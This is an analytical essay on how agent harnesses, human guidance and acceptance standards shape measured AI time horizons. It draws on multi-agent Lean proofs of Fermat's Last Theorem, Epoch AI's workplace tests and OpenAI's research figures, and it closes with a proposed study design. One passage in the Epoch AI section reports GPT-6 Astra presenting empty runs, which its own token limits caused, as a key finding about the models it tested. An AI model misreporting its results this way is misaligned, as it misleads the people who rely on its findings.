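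Reporting gains in percentage points also contributes to the pattern, because the same growth in time horizon adds fewer points when a model's success rate is far from 50%. This may be part of why the weaker models in Hu and colleagues' study gained little on ProgramBench.

### Which long projects resemble these cases

Almost none of these studies measures a time horizon, so applying their results to projects that take a person days or weeks is an inference. Three features of such projects resemble the conditions in which researchers found that the harness had large effects.

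The harness matters most when a task produces more text than fits in the context window. At AISI's rate, an agent would use 60 million tokens on a 40-hour project, and with the compaction settings of McFadyen and colleagues it would summarise its transcript about 15 times. If each summary had a 5% chance of dropping something essential, the agent would have a 46% chance of getting through all 15 without a loss. Halving the risk per summary would raise that chance to 68%. On a task that needs only one summary, the same improvement would raise it from 95% to 97.5%, which a benchmark of short tasks would hardly detect. Real losses are often less serious, especially if the agent can reread its instructions from a file.

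**Open-ended building work.** Writing a new program from a specification is more like ProgramBench than like fixing a bug, so a strong model may benefit from a harness that directs its exploration and testing. But the 7-to-9-point gains on ProgramBench were over mini-swe-agent, and OpenCode and Claude Code scored less than one point apart. Someone who already uses one full product shouldn't expect a similar gain from switching to another.

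The harness matters more in long unattended runs, because a command is more likely to hang, or a reply to hit the length limit, as the hours add up. The effect is largest when the harness responds to such a failure by ending the run, as OpenHands did with Kimi's malformed edits. A project that the user divides into short sessions should be affected less, because the user can restart the agent and restate any requirement that a summary left out.

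## What observation of deployed agents adds

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic reports that long-running autonomous harnesses drew out more of the model's coding ability than interactive use did. METR's runs are also autonomous, so people who use a model interactively may see less of its ability than its published time horizon suggests.

But the remark compares interactive and autonomous use more than it compares two pieces of software, and Claude Code supports both. Someone at the keyboard tends to hand over smaller jobs, interrupts more, and may lose patience with a model that reads for twenty minutes before editing anything. An autonomous run usually starts from a fuller written brief. Either habit could produce the difference even if the software were identical. The interactive result isn't necessarily worse, because the person also contributes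 some ability.

### Agent teams and Fermat's Last Theorem

With some purpose-built harnesses, agents have completed work far beyond the tasks in METR's suite. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only if someone spells out every step in a formal language such as Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years, and one holds a five-year grant to do it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using about 6 billion output tokens.

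The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the project moved to Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics, and a multi-agent harness based on Claude Code. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones, and other agents can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can find and reuse what others have proved.

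This looks like a large harness effect on a very long task. The platform kept a record of the project outside any agent's context window, so no agent had to rely on repeated summaries to keep track of it. But this was a before-and-after comparison with a single success. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof, and the people running the project had presumably learned from them too.

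A later run succeeded without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model, one leading and 999 helping, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. Each agent had a shell, a file editor and its own isolated computing environment, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. The team used a third as many output tokens as the September team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

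The model, the harness and the number of agents all changed between the two runs, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The later team also started with 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved.

Hardware can also limit a team of this size. Martin reports that when agents shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. An evaluator who counted those runs as failures would have underestimated the agents' mathematical ability.

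In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a similar software project in which sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 per session, which is close to the cost of one of AISI's cyber runs. A team of agents can apparently complete a very large job in sessions of ordinary size if each session builds on the shared code.

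According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and a defined result, but have trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Prove2Me's tree of statements and the later team's lead agent both brought the work closer to the first arrangement.

### Why the proof doesn't give a 50% horizon

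A 50% horizon of several years would mean that agents succeed on about half of projects of that length. The Fermat proof is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish. A company that tries 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of at least one success to announce, even though it should expect 19 failures. Anthropic disclosed the failed attempts at this proof, but estimating a horizon would also require results from other projects of similar size, including any that never succeeded.

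The work also divided into small pieces that a computer could check. The September proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. As an illustration, if the whole job would take one person five years, or about 10,000 working hours, the average theorem would take about 20 minutes. If it would take ten people five years, the average would be about 3.4 hours. Some theorems must have been far harder than average, but an agent with a horizon of a few hours could probably prove many of them, and Lean would reject its mistakes and let it try again. Coordinating thousands of pieces is itself a long task, and the early attempts failed at it.

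Human direction helped with coordination. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the September project, occasionally gave the agents high-level instructions, such as to finish one of Mazur's theorems soon. An instruction like this takes a minute to write and could save dozens of agents from days of less useful work. METR's agents get no such instructions.

Nobody steered the later team during its run, but its prompt included 59 intermediate milestones and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. Those reminders could keep an agent from giving up early, the most common failure Kwa and colleagues found in o1.

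The proof is still just as useful as evidence of what models can do at best, because one success shows that a task is possible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the proof contains no unproved placeholders. Customers can also use a smaller version of the arrangement. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

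### Work that fell short of a professional standard

Results were much less impressive when Epoch AI tested models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of those two models and four others in November. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

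In the previous round, in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and building interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. Because a time horizon counts only complete successes, these results would score zero.

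An agent can have a high average score without fully completing any task. If a task has 20 independent requirements, an agent with a 65% chance of meeting each one has almost no chance of meeting them all. Its chance of complete success rises to 12% at 90% per requirement and to 54% at 97%. The success rate could therefore stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly.

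Eleven tasks are also too few for a precise estimate, since an agent that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on work of this kind. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This selection favors failures, whereas Anthropic selected for success when it published the Fermat proof.

A better harness could have prevented some of the failures. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial study of other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A harness that flagged empty results might have caught this, as might a colleague who glanced at the data. A better harness seems less likely to have fixed Fable 5.1's cluttered graphic, since the model already had many examples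 of Epoch AI's style.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached that standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent when the benchmark was released reached it on 2.5%.

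The newer models ran in stronger harnesses, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the models. Running an older model in a new harness would help separate the two effects. A harness could plausibly make a difference by adding a final check of the files, which could catch some incomplete or malformed deliverables. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues attributes 35.7% of failures on this benchmark to such deliverables and another 45.6% to work below professional standard, which would probably be harder to fix.

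More resources don't always help either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

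OpenAI's data are easier to compare with a time horizon because they group tasks by length. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The estimate covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to agents.

If the typical task takes 2 hours 50 minutes and β is 0.86, these success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon would have doubled about every four months, close to METR's recent figure of 3.6 months. This is a rough estimate, because researchers may have given agents different work in October than in March.

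However, the level is very different from METR's. If a work week is 40 hours, the work-week tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues are about 17 times as long as the October estimate. A small token budget is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, enough for nine or ten runs like the one in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

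Much of the gap could come from whose working time the estimates use. METR times newcomers to a project, who on some tasks took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a two-to-four-hour task could take a newcomer 10 to 72 hours. The October horizon would then be about 12 to 42 hours by METR's measure, or up to about a work week.

The same correction would reduce the 33-fold gap that Naam found to between twofold and sevenfold. The correction is crude, since knowledge of the code won't save as much time on every research task. But it could explain most of the gap, which might otherwise look like evidence of a poor harness or an inflated benchmark.

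### What changes along with the harness

The harness was different in each of the settings below, but so were most of the working conditions:

| Setting | How clear the task was | What the agents had at the start | Human help during the run | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Mostly exact and self-contained | The task's own files | None | Passing the scorer without detected cheating |
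| Fermat, September | Exact | Lean's library of existing proofs | Occasional instructions | A complete proof that Lean accepts |
| Fermat, later run | Exact, with 59 milestones | The library and 47 proved lemmas | None | A complete proof that Lean accepts |
| Epoch AI, October | Often open-ended | About as much context as a new hire | None | Work that meets an employee's standard |

OpenAI's results suggest that agents' success can depend heavily on the kind of task. Its agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but, as Udinmwen reports, failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If the two kinds of task took people equally long, that gap would correspond to a 17-fold difference in time horizon. The gap may partly reflect how clear the tasks are. Someone checking a training run often knows what a problem looks like, while new inference code has to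 be fast, correct and compatible with the rest of a large system.

Familiarity with a project affects both the agent and the person it is compared with. A new hire learns a project over months, while an agent without saved notes starts from scratch on every task. Epoch AI gave its models the context a new hire would have, but not the experience an employee gains after the first week.

Human guidance can easily outweigh a typical difference between two mature harnesses. Suppose an agent succeeds alone on half of its tasks, and a person watching it rescues half of the failures by correcting it in time. Success rises to 75%, and the time horizon becomes 3.6 times as long. A user might credit this gain to Claude Code when most of it came from their own corrections, though a product that makes the agent's work easy to follow contributes some of the gain.

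A stricter standard of acceptance, by contrast, shortens the measured horizon. If half of an agent's results pass the automatic tests but a reviewer rejects a third of those, its success rate falls to 33% and its horizon shrinks by 55%. Switching to a stricter reviewer could therefore hide the benefit of a better harness. Lean's checks leave much less room for disagreement than a judgment about a graphic, so the Fermat project is a poor guide to work that depends on taste.

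### How to isolate the harness in real work

A company could measure the harness's contribution by running the same everyday tasks in two harnesses, for example Claude Code and METR's ReAct. The procedure could go like this:

1. Before any agent starts, a developer writes down the task and what would count as finished. Someone who knows the project estimates how long it would take them and how long it would take a skilled newcomer.
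2. The company makes two copies of the project as it stood when the task came up. Both harnesses get the same model version, instructions, project notes, token budget, reasoning effort and access to other systems.
3. The agents work unattended, and each harness keeps its own way of handling tools, context and subagents.
4. Reviewers who don't know which harness produced which result decide whether they would accept it unchanged. They also check the runs for cheating.

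Running each task in both harnesses reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them. If a fifth of the tasks succeed in only one harness, about 240 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 58%. Randomly assigning each task to a single harness would require about 1,200.

The company should choose the tasks before anyone knows how the agents will do on them. If developers hand over only work they expect Claude Code to finish, the study will measure the harnesses on tasks that suit Claude Code. The tasks should also include enough long ones to compare success rates at each length.

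Interactive use needs a separate part of the study, because a developer who has helped one agent through a task knows too much to help a second agent with it. In this part, the company would have to assign each task to one harness at random, and would record how many minutes the developer spent helping. Comparing the interactive and unattended results would show whether Claude Code's advantages appear only when a user is present, as METR suggested they might. It would also test Anthropic's remark about Mythos Preview under fairer conditions.

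Developers' habits could still bias the interactive results. Those who have used Claude Code for a year know how to phrase requests for it, so they would need some practice with the other harness first. The company would also have to keep both products at fixed versions, because an update partway through could change the result.

Reviewing the work could take more staff time than running the agents. The unattended part would produce 480 results. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take one person 240 hours, or six working weeks. Results from week-long tasks would take much longer to review properly.
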